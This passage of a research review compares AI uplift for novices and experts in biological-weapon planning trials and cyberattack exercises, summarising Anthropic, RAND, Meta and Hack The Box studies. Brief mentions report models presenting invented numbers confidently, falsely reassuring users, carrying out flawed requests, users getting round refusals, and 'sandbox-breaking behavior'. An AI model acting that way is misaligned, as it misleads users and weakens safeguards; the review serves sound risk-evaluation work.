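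Success on a long task also depends on its hardest steps. Suppose a novice has a 90% chance of completing each of two easy steps and a 20% chance of completing a hard one. If the chances are independent, the novice has about a 16% chance of completing all three. If AI makes the two easy steps certain but doesn't help with the hard one, the overall chance rises only to 20%. If AI instead raises the chance of completing the hard step to 60%, without changing the easy ones, the overall chance triples to about 49%. So AI could improve most steps of a process and still make little difference to the outcome, until a better model solves the hard step.

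Scale AI's *LLM Novice Uplift* acknowledges that people would still have to put knowledge from its digital tests into practice. The digital results show that AI can supply much of the information novices lack, but not that novices can use that information in the laboratory.

### Newer models and users

As of early October 2026, no randomised laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appears to have been published. Models have improved a great deal since the earlier trials. A model that made fewer mistakes with genetic sequences could help with the task on which Active Site's AI group fell behind. People may also have become better at using AI, and software that connects models to laboratory equipment could reduce the need for manual skill. The low completion rate in 2025 is therefore not a reliable upper limit on what novices could do with current systems.

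New AI models can come out before a laboratory trial finishes. Four frontier models came out while Active Site's trial was under way, according to the METR post. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of dedicated work. The post suggests that skilled staff are a bigger constraint than money, and proposes running such trials about every six months to check the predictions of faster tests.

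The trial could also have underestimated AI's usefulness outside the study, because real users might have longer to learn how to work with the models. Or it could have overestimated that usefulness, because Active Site provided a fully equipped laboratory and all the necessary materials, which a novice working alone would have had to obtain. Active Site also set the tasks separately, so participants never had to combine them into one complete project.

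This kind of trial would be harder to run with experts. They are more difficult to recruit, and when they attempt something new, there may be no established result to judge their success against. The available trials with PhD biologists, including Anthropic's, have mostly tested written plans.

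## Anthropic's trials with novices, PhD biologists and specialists

Anthropic has tested its Claude models on biology tasks with people of increasing expertise. In 2025 it was mainly concerned with attackers who had a basic scientific education. When it could no longer rule out that its models would substantially help such attackers, it moved on to trials with PhD biologists and, in 2026, with specialists in the subject of the task.

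None of these trials gave novices and experts the same model and compared each group with similar people who had no AI. Later trials used better models as well as more expert participants, so a bigger gain in a later trial could be due to either. Anthropic came closest to a direct comparison with PhD biologists who specialised in the subject and those who did not. With AI, the non-specialists did better in the first comparison, and the specialists did slightly better in the second.

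### Planning trials with Claude 4

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes several controlled trials in which people had up to two days to plan how they would acquire a biological weapon. One group used only basic internet resources, while the other also had a version of Claude without safeguards. In the Claude Opus 4 trial, each group had 8 to 10 people, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). Anthropic hired the participants through Sepal AI and Mercor, which supply contractors to AI developers. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

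People with Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored much higher than the control group and made substantially fewer critical errors. Anthropic's *System card* (2025), its report on the models' safety testing, also covers expert reviews and automated tests. Based on all these results, Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 would help people with basic scientific training, so it released the model with stricter safeguards.

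RAND's trial had found no such benefit from 2023 chatbots. Anthropic attributes the change to better models, which is probably partly right. But Anthropic's participants also had an unrestricted model and only two days, whereas RAND's teams had models with safeguards and seven weeks to search the internet. Both differences would make AI look more useful even if the models were equally capable.

It is also unclear how inexperienced the participants were. Anthropic interprets the results as evidence about non-expert attackers, but neither its account nor the Future of Life Institute's describes the participants' training.

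Anthropic also ran a small laboratory pilot in 2024, in which eight people attempted basic procedures with either Claude or the internet alone. Anthropic found no evidence of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, which left little room for AI to help. It suggested that practical know-how might be less of an obstacle than many people believed. But very few novices finished the harder tasks in Active Site's much larger trial, so this may be true only of simple procedures.

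### PhD biologists write a laboratory protocol

Anthropic's next trials tested whether AI could help people who already had advanced training. Anthropic ran the first for the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and listed it under the next level of its safety scale. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, gives the results of that trial and two later ones.

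The participants were PhD-level biologists with no experience in biological weapons or biodefence. They had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for a difficult but published virology procedure. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any of which would have ruined the procedure.

| Group | Size | Average critical failures out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 6 people | about 11.6 (unofficial figure) |
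| With Opus 4.5 | 10 people | 5.6 |
| With Opus 4.6 | 10 people | 6.6 |
| With Mythos Preview | 12 people | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

Anthropic shows the internet-only average in a chart but does not state the number. The 11.6 comes from jc-aiwiki's *Claude Mythos Preview*, an unofficial wiki page. The wiki also gives 6.5 for Opus 4.6, where Anthropic gives 6.6, so its numbers may have been read off the chart. If 11.6 is about right, biologists with Mythos Preview made 63% fewer critical failures than those with the internet alone. Anthropic describes this difference as significant.

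However, nobody in any group produced a complete protocol, so none would have worked as written. All but two participants had at least four critical failures. Four errors should be easier to repair than eleven or twelve, but only for someone who can find them. Anthropic had decided to treat the result as notable if the group with AI averaged fewer than 1.8 failures, but that group averaged 4.3.

The differences between models are less certain. Biologists with Opus 4.6 had more critical failures than those with the older Opus 4.5, although we would expect a newer model to help more. The Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days, while the later groups had three, and Anthropic says such differences may have affected the results. Chance could also have produced a gap of one failure between groups of ten. The gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 is larger, at 2.3 failures, but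 Anthropic reports only that Mythos Preview users did better on average.

Without a human user, Mythos Preview averaged 4.0 failures, slightly fewer than the biologists who worked with it. Its five protocols had three to five failures each and scored between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of the biologists' results. The best biologist had only two failures, so some people may have improved on what the model could do alone, but the average PhD biologist added nothing measurable. The model's solo runs also used more tools than the biologists had, and there were only five such runs.

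Zhang and colleagues found something similar among novices, many of whom would have scored higher by submitting a model's answer. A novice who could set up the same AI agent and submit its protocol would probably score about as well as a PhD biologist with AI. AI would then remove most of the advantage of a doctorate on this written task. Anthropic's trial had no novices, so it did not test this.

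### What the expert reviewers found

Anthropic also asked more than a dozen experts, including virologists, immunologists and biosecurity researchers, to work with Mythos Preview and rate it from 0 to 4. A 2 meant the model saved an expert meaningful time, a 3 meant it was comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 meant it offered rare insights like those of a world-leading expert. The median score was 2. Two biology experts gave it a 3, and nobody gave it a 4.

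In a separate exercise, ten PhD-level biologists without relevant weapons or defence experience spent up to 16 hours planning a catastrophic scenario with the model. External graders found technical gaps in even the best plans. The model had sometimes developed a participant's unworkable idea at length without pointing out problems with it.

The expert reviewers, by contrast, consistently produced largely feasible scenarios. Anthropic concludes that the model is a powerful "force-multiplier of existing capabilities", which suggests that it helps capable people more. The comparison is weak evidence for this, partly because the experts judged the feasibility of their own scenarios, while outside graders assessed the other biologists' plans. Anthropic also acknowledges that experts can find credible routes to catastrophic harm without the model, so their better plans may reflect what they already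 knew.

### Helping most where the user knows least

Several reviewers independently observed that Mythos Preview helps users most in the subjects they know least. The model could still be a force multiplier that helps experts more than novices, because the reviewers were comparing subjects, not users. A virologist might learn little from AI about virology but a great deal about statistics, then use knowledge of both to finish a project that a novice could not.

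Both can be true, as a simple example shows. Suppose a project has three parts, each in a different field, and people have a 90% chance of getting a part right in a field they know and a 30% chance in one they don't. AI helps only in the fields they don't know, where it raises the chance to 70%. An expert in one of the fields goes from an 8% chance of completing the project to 44%, a gain of 36 points. A novice in all three goes from 3% to 34%, a gain of about 32 points, which is slightly smaller than the expert's gain but much larger relative to the starting chance.

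One reviewer warned that the model may seem more helpful in unfamiliar fields only because people miss more of its errors there. A virologist who sees three mistakes in an answer about virology might see none in an equally flawed answer about chemistry. The software developers in METR's first trial misjudged AI's effect even on code they knew well, and judging it in an unfamiliar field is probably harder.

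The two observations therefore don't conflict, but neither shows whether AI helps novices more than experts. All the reviewers were experts in something, and the observation about unfamiliar fields is an impression, not a comparison with people who had no AI.

### Generalists and specialists with the same model

In June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reported a more direct comparison. The two are versions of the same model, with tighter safeguards on Fable. In an exercise run with the consultancy Frontier Design, six PhD-level biologists each worked with an expert in using language models. They had 16 hours to design a strategy for protecting a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease.

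Three teams had a specialist in plant disease, and two of these specialists were world-leading experts. The other three teams had a general microbiologist. Independent experts graded the results, and two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic says this suggests that access to Mythos 5 "nullified the difference in specialist knowledge".

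That conclusion holds only if specialists would have done better without AI. They probably would have, but no team worked without the model, so the exercise did not measure the gap that AI is supposed to have closed. The ranking could also be due to chance. If specialist knowledge made no difference, generalist teams would still take the top two places 20% of the time, as would specialist teams.

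The graders also estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI tools, averaging 72.5. This implies a very large time saving, but it is an estimate by people who judged the finished plans, not a measurement of anyone working without AI.

Anthropic and Frontier Design repeated the exercise for the next version of the model, with two specialist teams and three generalist teams. This time the specialist teams scored slightly higher, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September. But the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the strongest generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

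Frontier Design concluded that generalists had largely closed the expertise gap, while specialists kept a modest edge because they could spot small technical problems and suggest alternatives. For example, specialists noticed that some of the genes involved acted on connected pathways, which created a trade-off the model had not mentioned.

Both exercises suggest that a good general biologist with AI can come close to a specialist with AI on a written plan. This would be skill-levelling, but within a narrow range, because the generalists had doctorates in microbiology and every team had someone skilled at using language models. A person with neither advantage might have done far worse.

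### Who catches the model's errors

Other findings on the same models suggest that scientific expertise still matters. In a chemistry trial with Mythos 5, ten PhD chemists worked independently on a problem outside their expertise, seven with the model and three with only the internet. Anthropic reports significant uplift over the internet-only group, and participants judged that the model had made up for some of the expertise they lacked. But with only three people in the control group, one unusually weak chemist there could make the model look much more helpful than it was.

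Across its chemistry evaluations, Anthropic also found that the model performed at a level matching the user's scientific expertise. People who knew more and were better at drawing information out of the model got more from it. The model appears to have widened differences in skill in these evaluations and narrowed them in the crop exercise.

The difference may come from the kind of expertise users have. A general microbiologist can ask a sensible question about plant disease, recognise an implausible answer and follow up on it, leaving the model to supply the specialist facts. Someone without scientific training may not know what to ask or when to object. If so, AI could narrow the gap between PhD biologists in different specialties while widening the gap between all of them and the general public. Anthropic has not published a trial that compares these groups on the same task with the same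 model.

The model's weaknesses make such an effect plausible. The reviewers of Mythos 5 found that it favoured complicated designs over simpler ones that were more likely to work, and occasionally made errors that would be catastrophic if unnoticed. It presented invented numbers as confidently as ones it had looked up. Its protocols remained superficial until an expert refined them. External reviewers saw it detect scientific flaws in a request and then carry it out anyway.

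With Mythos 5.1, Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while others carried them forward. The model tended to reassure people that practical obstacles would not be a problem but readily revised its plans when someone objected, so two users could start with the same flawed plan and end up with very different ones.

Anthropic's STEM fellows, who joined these tests for the first time in September, had a similar experience. The model contributed substantially to their designs and pushed back on some weak ideas. But the fellows needed their own subject knowledge to phrase questions that produced useful answers, and reviewers rated the resulting plans only marginally feasible.

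In another trial with Mythos 5, Anthropic formed five three-person teams, each with a PhD biologist, an operational expert and an experienced user of language models. Participants reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic calls these "non-expert teams" because no member specialised in biological weapons or defence. Under most other studies' definitions, the biologists would count as technical non-specialists or even experts, not novices.

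### Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the model's biology results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Teams had 16 hours for one of two scenarios, involving either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare-earth elements.

A team with bacteriophage experts submitted the highest-rated report. This fits the small specialist advantage in the second crop exercise, but one team is weak evidence about specialists in general. No report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so the task may be too hard to show much difference between groups.

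Graders estimated that the submissions made with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 for those made with Opus 5.5, another recent Anthropic model. The estimate for the crop exercise in June was 72.5 days, but the tasks were different, so the gap doesn't show that the newer models save less time.

In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the rare-earth scenario. With Mythos 5.1, seven of nine participants in the crop exercise had said the same. These answers are hard to interpret without a control group. People who plan their work around a tool may underestimate what they could have done without it, and a group without AI might have submitted a simpler plan that graders rated nearly as highly.

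Anthropic found Mythos 5.2 highly capable at reviewing literature and analysing data but poor at judging whether an idea was new or which technical details mattered. It cited papers that were only superficially relevant and overestimated the novelty of small changes to existing work. Specialists are the most likely to notice either mistake, so these weaknesses would again favour them.

### The small number of experts

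Outside critics of the Mythos 5.1 assessment accept Anthropic's conclusion that the model cannot replace the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons. But they object that the conclusion depends too heavily on subjective ratings from a few people, perhaps fewer than ten. They also note that Anthropic reported no independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks, although it had outside groups examine other risks.

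The ratings support the first objection. Only three chemistry experts scored Mythos 5.1. Two gave it a 3, meaning it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a 0, meaning it was no more useful than textbooks or a simple web search. The average was 2, but would have been 3 without the third reviewer. Biology reviewers who had tried both models rated Mythos 5.1 no higher than Mythos 5, even though Anthropic considers the newer model modestly more capable. Either the improvement did not make it more useful to experts, or the ratings were too imprecise to show the difference.

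Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.2 but wants the company to say what result would have changed it. He doubts that this kind of testing would reveal in advance when a model had become much more dangerous. A small panel with no fixed cutoff leaves a lot of room for judgment, especially when each new model is only slightly better than the last.

Anthropic does not appear to have replied directly to the criticism about expert numbers. It had already acknowledged in April, when it published the Mythos Preview results, that its assessments increasingly relied on subjective judgment. For Mythos 5, it also used a separate panel from Deloitte, which reached conclusions similar to the other reviewers'. The exercise for Mythos 5.2 was larger than the crop exercises, with 16 people answering the question about each scenario.

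Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that three outside organisations, the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design, tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release. Frontier Design had helped run the earlier crop exercises, so its involvement is not an independent check on the method used in them.

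The comparison of generalists and specialists included too few teams for even the most one-sided ranking in either exercise to be statistically significant at the usual 5% cutoff. With three teams on each side, all the teams on one side would outrank all those on the other by chance 10% of the time. With two specialist teams and three generalist teams, this would happen 20% of the time.

It would be hard to recruit enough specialists for a study large enough to settle the question. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups, a study needs about 64 teams in each. To have the same chance of detecting an equally large difference between the uplift of generalists and that of specialists, it would need about 126 teams in each of four groups: generalists with and without AI, and specialists with and without AI. That would require around 250 specialists,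 and few narrow fields have that many people available for a two-day exercise.

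## Cyberattack tasks by skill level

Researchers can score a cyberattack exercise more objectively than a written biology plan. In a capture-the-flag challenge, they hide a short piece of text, the flag, in a computer system they built with deliberate weaknesses. Anyone who finds the flag has solved the challenge, so experts don't have to judge the result.

Trials of this kind with chatbots mostly suggest that novices gain more than people with more skill, but few of the differences are statistically clear. AI agents have since solved challenges that nearly everyone using a chatbot failed to solve. Agents may matter more to novices than anything the chatbot trials measured, but nobody has yet tested them properly with novices.

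### RAND's trial for the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to find out how much AI helps attackers below expert level. Between September 2025 and January 2026, Aguirre and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 157 participants, who had eight hours. Half could use leading models of the time as chatbots, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the other half worked without AI.

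RAND sorted participants by skill and reported results for novices and for "technical participants". Some of the technical participants had a background in cybersecurity, but the trial mostly compares novices with technical non-specialists, so it provides little evidence about how much AI would help a professional hacker.

The tasks covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. They formed three attack chains of different difficulty. Each chain was a series of questions that led from the start of an attack to its goal, and participants had to answer all of them to complete the chain.

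| Effect of AI | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the easiest chain | 18 points more | 5 points more |
| Speed of those who completed a challenge | 2.2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |
| Completing the harder chains | Almost nobody, with or without AI | Almost nobody, with or without AI |

RAND says its estimates of uplift in completing the chains were generally not statistically significant for either novices or technical participants. The gains in speed were not significant either. The estimates were larger for novices, which RAND calls limited evidence of skill-levelling.

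A rough calculation can assume that the two tiers were the same size, with about 39 people in each group, and that about half of the participants completed the easiest chain. A gain of 18 points would then be 1.6 times its standard error, too little to be statistically significant. The 13-point difference between the novices' gain and the technical participants' gain would be even less certain. If AI helped both tiers equally, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 40% of the time. RAND would have needed around 1,900 participants, 12 times as many as it had, for an 80% chance of detecting a true 13-point difference.

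Ceiling and floor effects may also have distorted the comparison. Many technical participants may have been able to complete the easiest chain without AI, and almost nobody finished the harder ones.

The speed figures have a different weakness, because RAND could only time the people who finished, and AI may have changed who finished. Suppose that three of ten novices finish without AI, taking four hours each. With AI, three equally able novices finish in an hour and a half, and two weaker ones finish in five hours. AI made the three able novices 2.7 times as fast and let two others finish who would otherwise have failed, but the average time fell only from 4 hours to 2.9, which is 1.4 times as fast. Comparing only finishers can therefore understate how much AI helped, and the error may be larger for novices.

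### Help in getting started and help in carrying on

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and distinguish it from "execution" uplift, which would improve performance on all the tasks. They think AI gave novices some mixture of basic skills and motivation to continue.

AI that helps novices only with onboarding can have a much smaller effect on the outcome than AI that helps at every step. If a novice has a 70% chance of getting through each question in a chain of five, they have about a 17% chance of completing the chain. If AI raises the chance to 90% on the first question only, the overall chance rises to 22%, because most novices who get past that question still get stuck later. If it raises the chance to 90% on every question, the overall chance rises to 59%.

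Onboarding can still do harm. If many people give up on hacking in the first hour because they can't set up the tools or understand what they see, AI could help more people keep trying, and some of them will learn. RAND advises AI developers to avoid enabling new would-be attackers and companies to prepare for more persistent attackers.

However, the motivation effect is hard to extrapolate from a trial to real attacks, because volunteers have little to lose by giving up on an exercise. Someone with a strong reason to attack a target might have persisted without a chatbot's encouragement, while a bored teenager might have given up.

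The pattern could also hide some execution uplift. Without AI, only the more able novices reach the later questions. If AI gets weaker novices past the first question, the group attempting the second will be less able on average than the group that got there without AI. Their success rate on the second question might then look no better, even if AI helped every one of them with it. The comparison on the first question avoids this problem because everyone attempts it.

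A case study by Schachner and Wachter (2026), *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, offers some evidence that AI can help beginners get started. An AI agent gave a student new to hacking an overview and a structure to follow, but the study covered only that one person. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues found that 38 novices got nearly one step further on average with AI-written code than with the internet alone, and that weaker performers gained the most. Some of the weaker performers' improvement may have been regression to the mean.

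### Meta's trial with security experts

Unlike RAND's trial, an older one included experts. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) tested whether Meta's Llama 3 405B model helped 62 Meta employees with attack exercises. Half were experts in offensive security, which involves testing systems by attacking them. Meta calls the other half novices, but they had technical backgrounds, so most would count as technical non-specialists.

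Each person spent an hour on one challenge with access to search engines but not AI, then an hour on a different challenge of similar difficulty with Llama 3. The researchers counted how many phases of the attack people completed, from exploring the network to gaining greater control of the system.

With AI, novices completed 22% more phases and spent about nine minutes less on each, while experts completed 6% fewer and saved less than two minutes on each. Neither change in completion was statistically significant, and no novice fully completed either challenge.

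The direction matches RAND's result, but the design could have produced it even if the model was useless. Everyone worked without AI first, so they could apply what they learned in the first hour to the second. Novices had much more to learn from an hour's practice than professionals did, so they would probably have improved more. A better design would have given a random half of each group the AI first.

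Wan and colleagues list other problems that could have hidden a benefit. Some sessions ran over into participants' scheduled meetings, which added time pressure in the second hour. Some participants also let the model finish long answers so that the observers would have the full output.

Experts had mixed opinions of the model. One thought it was good at weighing possible next steps but poor at finding a specific way in, and another complained that it slowed people down by trying to be too helpful. These comments resemble those of the experienced programmers in METR's first trial, who already knew what to do and lost time checking suggestions. Llama 3 is now far behind the leading models, so the trial is mainly useful as an early attempt to compare experts and non-experts on the same tasks.

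### The same challenges with an AI agent

In 2026, Sperisen and colleagues at RAND retried RAND's challenges with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved every challenge, including those that almost no participant had solved in eight hours. Each challenge took less than an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20 in model usage fees.

The researchers gave the agent simple instructions that contained no meaningful cybersecurity knowledge, and stepped in only occasionally, when a program had stopped responding. They conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. They also consider it reasonable to assume that unskilled people will soon be able to break into many systems that lack security updates, if they can't already.

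If that's right, AI would almost eliminate the difference between novices and technical people on these tasks, because the agent would do nearly all the work for both. But because almost everyone would succeed, the challenges could no longer show whether more skilled people get any extra benefit from AI.

But RAND tested no novices in the second study. Its researchers had already run a trial on the challenges, knew that each one had a solution and could tell when the agent had stalled. A beginner might wait an hour for a frozen program or accept a false report of success. Installing the agent can also deter people who rarely use computers for technical work. RAND thinks this obstacle is shrinking quickly, partly because a chatbot can explain how to install it.

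One model also used progress that a different model had left on the same system, which saved it time and money. The times and costs therefore don't always reflect what an agent would need starting from scratch. RAND treats this behaviour as a separate risk, since an agent might exploit a real system that an earlier attacker had compromised and nobody had fully repaired.

The challenges were also easier than a real attack in that nobody was defending the systems. A real company may notice an intruder and shut off access. A novice who depends on an agent might not know how to respond, or even realise that someone had noticed. RAND recommends adding active defenders to future tests, but acknowledges that this would be more expensive and that results would depend on the defenders' skill.

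An AI agent's performance may depend more on money than on the user's skill. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on simulated attacks, including a 32-step attack on a company network. Letting a model use 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that models process) instead of 10 million improved results by up to 59%. Getting this improvement took no particular technical skill, so novices with a large enough budget could buy it as easily as experts.

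The retest shows what the agent can do with very little guidance, but not how often real novices would manage to provide that guidance. To measure novices' uplift from agents, RAND could repeat its original trial with Claude Code in place of the chatbots. It would need harder challenges to also compare novices with more skilled people.

### Hack The Box's comparison of teams

Data from a large hacking competition appear to show the opposite pattern, with AI helping skilled people most. In November 2025, the training company Hack The Box held a three-day event with 36 challenges. The company's briefing for security managers, *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, compares 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision with 958 teams that worked without AI.

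Mitchell (2026) reported in the news article *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* that elite teams with AI solved challenges about four times as fast as elite teams without it, while lower-performing teams with AI were 12.5% slower than similar teams without it. Hack The Box attributed the slowdown to agents that got stuck repeating themselves and to people who did not know how to supervise the agents.

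The share of challenges solved shows a different pattern.

| Teams compared | Solve rate with AI, as a multiple of the rate without | Speed with AI, as a multiple of the speed without |
|---|---|---|
| All teams | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Top 10% | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Top 5% | 1.69 | 4.1 |

AI teams had the largest advantage in challenges solved when the comparison included all teams, and the smallest when it included only the best teams. Their advantage in speed grew as the comparison narrowed to better teams. Someone could use the same competition to argue that AI helps weaker teams more, based on challenges solved, or that it helps stronger teams more, based on speed.

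Sources disagree about AI's overall effect on speed. Hack The Box reports that AI teams were 43% faster across all teams that solved challenges, whereas Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that they were marginally slower on average. Both could be right, because Hack The Box used the median time for each challenge. A few very slow solutions barely affect the median but could raise the average considerably.

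The 3.2-fold advantage also depends on how Hack The Box calculated it. It computed a ratio for each challenge and then averaged the ratios, which gives a lot of weight to challenges that few teams solved. For example, if 40% of AI teams and 20% of other teams solve an easy challenge, the ratio is 2. If 2% and 0.4% solve a hard one, the ratio is 5. The average is 3.5, even though the AI teams solved only about twice as many challenges overall. In the actual data, among teams that solved at least one challenge, the AI teams solved 27% of the challenges and the others 16%, a ratio of 1.7.

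None of these ratios measures uplift, because teams chose whether to use AI. A team that took the time to obtain an AI agent and connect it to the necessary tools may be more committed than average. More than half of the teams without AI solved nothing, and some of them may have looked at a couple of challenges and left.

Some very strong hackers may also have preferred to compete without AI, which would make AI look less useful among the top teams. We can't tell whether this effect or the opposite one was larger without knowing how good the teams were before the competition.

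Hack The Box had no such measure. It grouped teams by their final ranking, which AI had already influenced. A beginner with an excellent agent could finish near the top and count as elite, and an experienced hacker whose agent kept failing could finish near the bottom. Teams with the best-working agents would therefore tend to be in the elite group, which would make AI look best there.

The briefing then presents these rankings as career stages. Its "early career" figure covers all the teams, including the elite ones, and its "mid career" figure covers the top quarter. The data therefore don't show that AI slowed down junior employees or sped up senior ones.

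The elite group was also small. If Hack The Box took the top 5% of each group separately, it compared six AI teams with 48 teams without AI. The best team without AI solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI team solved 32. The briefing presents this as evidence that skilled people still have an edge, but the group without AI had eight times as many teams, so we would expect its best team to score higher even if the two groups were equally good.

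Hack The Box, which published the briefing, also has a financial interest in the conclusion, because it sells training in cybersecurity and in working with AI, and the briefing recommends investing in both. The numbers could still be right, but this interest is a reason to be cautious about the interpretation that inexperienced staff gain a "productivity illusion" from AI and need more training, since the competition did not measure what anyone had learned.

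### Students who all had an AI assistant

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study, looked more closely at what people do with AI during a competition. It studied 41 participants, mostly undergraduates, in a 24-hour university event with 17 new challenges. All participants had access to several Claude models through an assistant, so there was no control group and the study cannot measure uplift at any skill level.

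Skill with AI may partly make up for a lack of security knowledge. Among participants who reported little security knowledge but a lot of experience with AI, 64% achieved intermediate or high scores. Among those who reported little of either, 85% solved one challenge or none. The highest scores went to people who reported knowing a lot about both.

There are two reasons to be cautious about these percentages. First, the paper's participant counts appear to leave only three people with low security knowledge and high AI experience, and 64% is not a possible share of three. The researchers may have used a different cutoff between low and high for this comparison. Second, they measured AI experience by asking how many security challenges people had solved with AI. People who have solved more than ten have shown some ability at security challenges as well as at using AI, so their high scores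 are unsurprising.

The chat records show more clearly how experience helped. Before the event, most participants said they preferred to understand AI-written code before running it, but they typically ran it and reported the result within about 23 seconds, and they hardly ever rejected a suggestion. Participants with little security knowledge often followed a wrong idea for a long time on the harder challenges. Those with more knowledge told the model what they had noticed and suspected, which gave it a better starting point.

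Some of the weakest participants submitted the same challenge repeatedly, hoping for a better answer. That worked 13% of the time, about half the success rate of AI novices in general. One participant with no security background did much better by asking the model to explain things and using the explanations in the next request. This person solved several challenges and came second among those with no experience, but said the main difficulty was not knowing what to ask.

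### Refusals and the user's skill

Safeguards may affect novices more than skilled users. In the student competition, 91% of the refusals and similar safeguard problems occurred in the chats of people with little AI experience. Tang and colleagues attribute much of this to how these participants phrased their requests. For example, a blunt request for someone's private information looks harmful even when the person is fictional and the request is part of a game.

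Half of the people with AI in RAND's trial also ran into refusals, and 40% of those (about one in five AI users) needed three or more further messages. The extra effort probably reduced the uplift RAND measured. DFRLab's earlier paper *Hacking with AI* (2024) similarly found that safeguards seemed to make models less useful to novices who wanted general instructions for an attack, although some found ways around them.

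A skilled attacker is more likely to need help with one small piece of the work, such as a short program or the text of an email, and that request can look like an ordinary one. Safeguards might therefore widen the gap between novices and experts even if the underlying model would narrow it. None of these studies tested this directly.

### Agents against people in the same competition

Tang and colleagues also had AI agents attempt the students' challenges on their own. They tried four agents, each with three of the models that the students could use. The best combination scored 4,900 points out of 7,700, which would have placed it second in the competition. It ran for about four hours and cost roughly $95. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 scored 4,600, enough for third place.

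RAND changed both the model and the way it was used between its two studies, so it could not separate the effects of the two changes. This comparison comes closer to doing so, because the agents and the students had the same models. It suggests that many students got less out of the models than the models could achieve when choosing their own next steps. But the second-place result came from the best of 12 combinations, the weakest of which solved only one of the 17 challenges, and the agents could make up to three attempts at each challenge.

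Skilled help still improved the best agent's result. With occasional guidance from its developers, the agent solved two of the five challenges it had failed, which raised its score to 5,700 and would have won the competition. On one of those two, it had used its whole budget trying to run a program that could not work on its system. Someone experienced in analysing software told it to examine the code instead and later pointed out what it had missed.

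A novice probably would not have known to suggest that. But a novice who could start the agent would have needed no such knowledge for the 12 challenges it solved alone. An expert's advantage in this competition would have come from the other five.

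## Why the results differ between cases

AI helped the weakest customer support workers most, but it left the weaker half of Kenyan business owners worse off. The studies differed in their tasks, participants, AI tools and designs, and any of these differences could explain the conflicting results. The table lists the main studies, leaving out small pilots and tests in which AI worked alone.

| Study | Participants and task | AI | Gain by skill level | Scale | Same conditions for each skill level? |
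|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Support workers at a software company | Probably GPT-3, 2020–21 | Lowest fifth 0.53, highest fifth 0.02 | Extra issues resolved per hour | Yes, but not randomised |
| Ni and colleagues | Support workers at Alibaba | Model from about late 2023 | Lower-rated workers gained most, top fifth got worse | Customer ratings | Yes, randomised |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | Consultants planning a shoe launch | GPT-4, 2023 | Lower half 43%, upper half 17% | Change from own earlier score | Same AI, but no controls for each half |
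| Otis and colleagues | Kenyan business owners seeking advice | GPT-4, 2023 | Low performers about −10%, high performers about +15% | Business performance | Yes, randomised |
| Cui and colleagues | Microsoft developers at work | Copilot autocomplete, 2022–23 | Juniors 40%, seniors 7% | Extra pull requests | Yes, randomised |
| Becker and colleagues | Experienced developers in their own code | Claude 3.5 and 3.7, early 2025 | Experts took 19% longer | Time per task | One skill level only |
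| Daniotti and colleagues | GitHub users | Models up to 2024 | Early-career no clear gain, seniors 6.2% | Extra commits | Same method, but users chose AI |
| Mouton and colleagues | Teams planning a biological attack | Chatbots, 2023 | Main teams −0.22 | Points out of 9 | No, inexperienced teams had no controls |
| OpenAI's 2024 trial | Biologists and students answering threat questions | GPT-4, 2023 | Experts 0.88, students 0.25 | Accuracy points out of 10 | No, experts had an unrestricted model |
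| Zhang and colleagues | Novices on digital biology tasks | Leading models, 2025 | Novices about 12 | Percentage points of accuracy | No, experts had no AI |
| Hong and colleagues | Novices in a laboratory | Leading models, mid-2025 | Novices −1.4 | Percentage points completing the core tasks | One skill level only |
| Anthropic's protocol trial | PhD biologists writing a protocol | Mythos Preview, 2026 | Experts about 7 fewer | Critical failures out of 18 | One skill level only |
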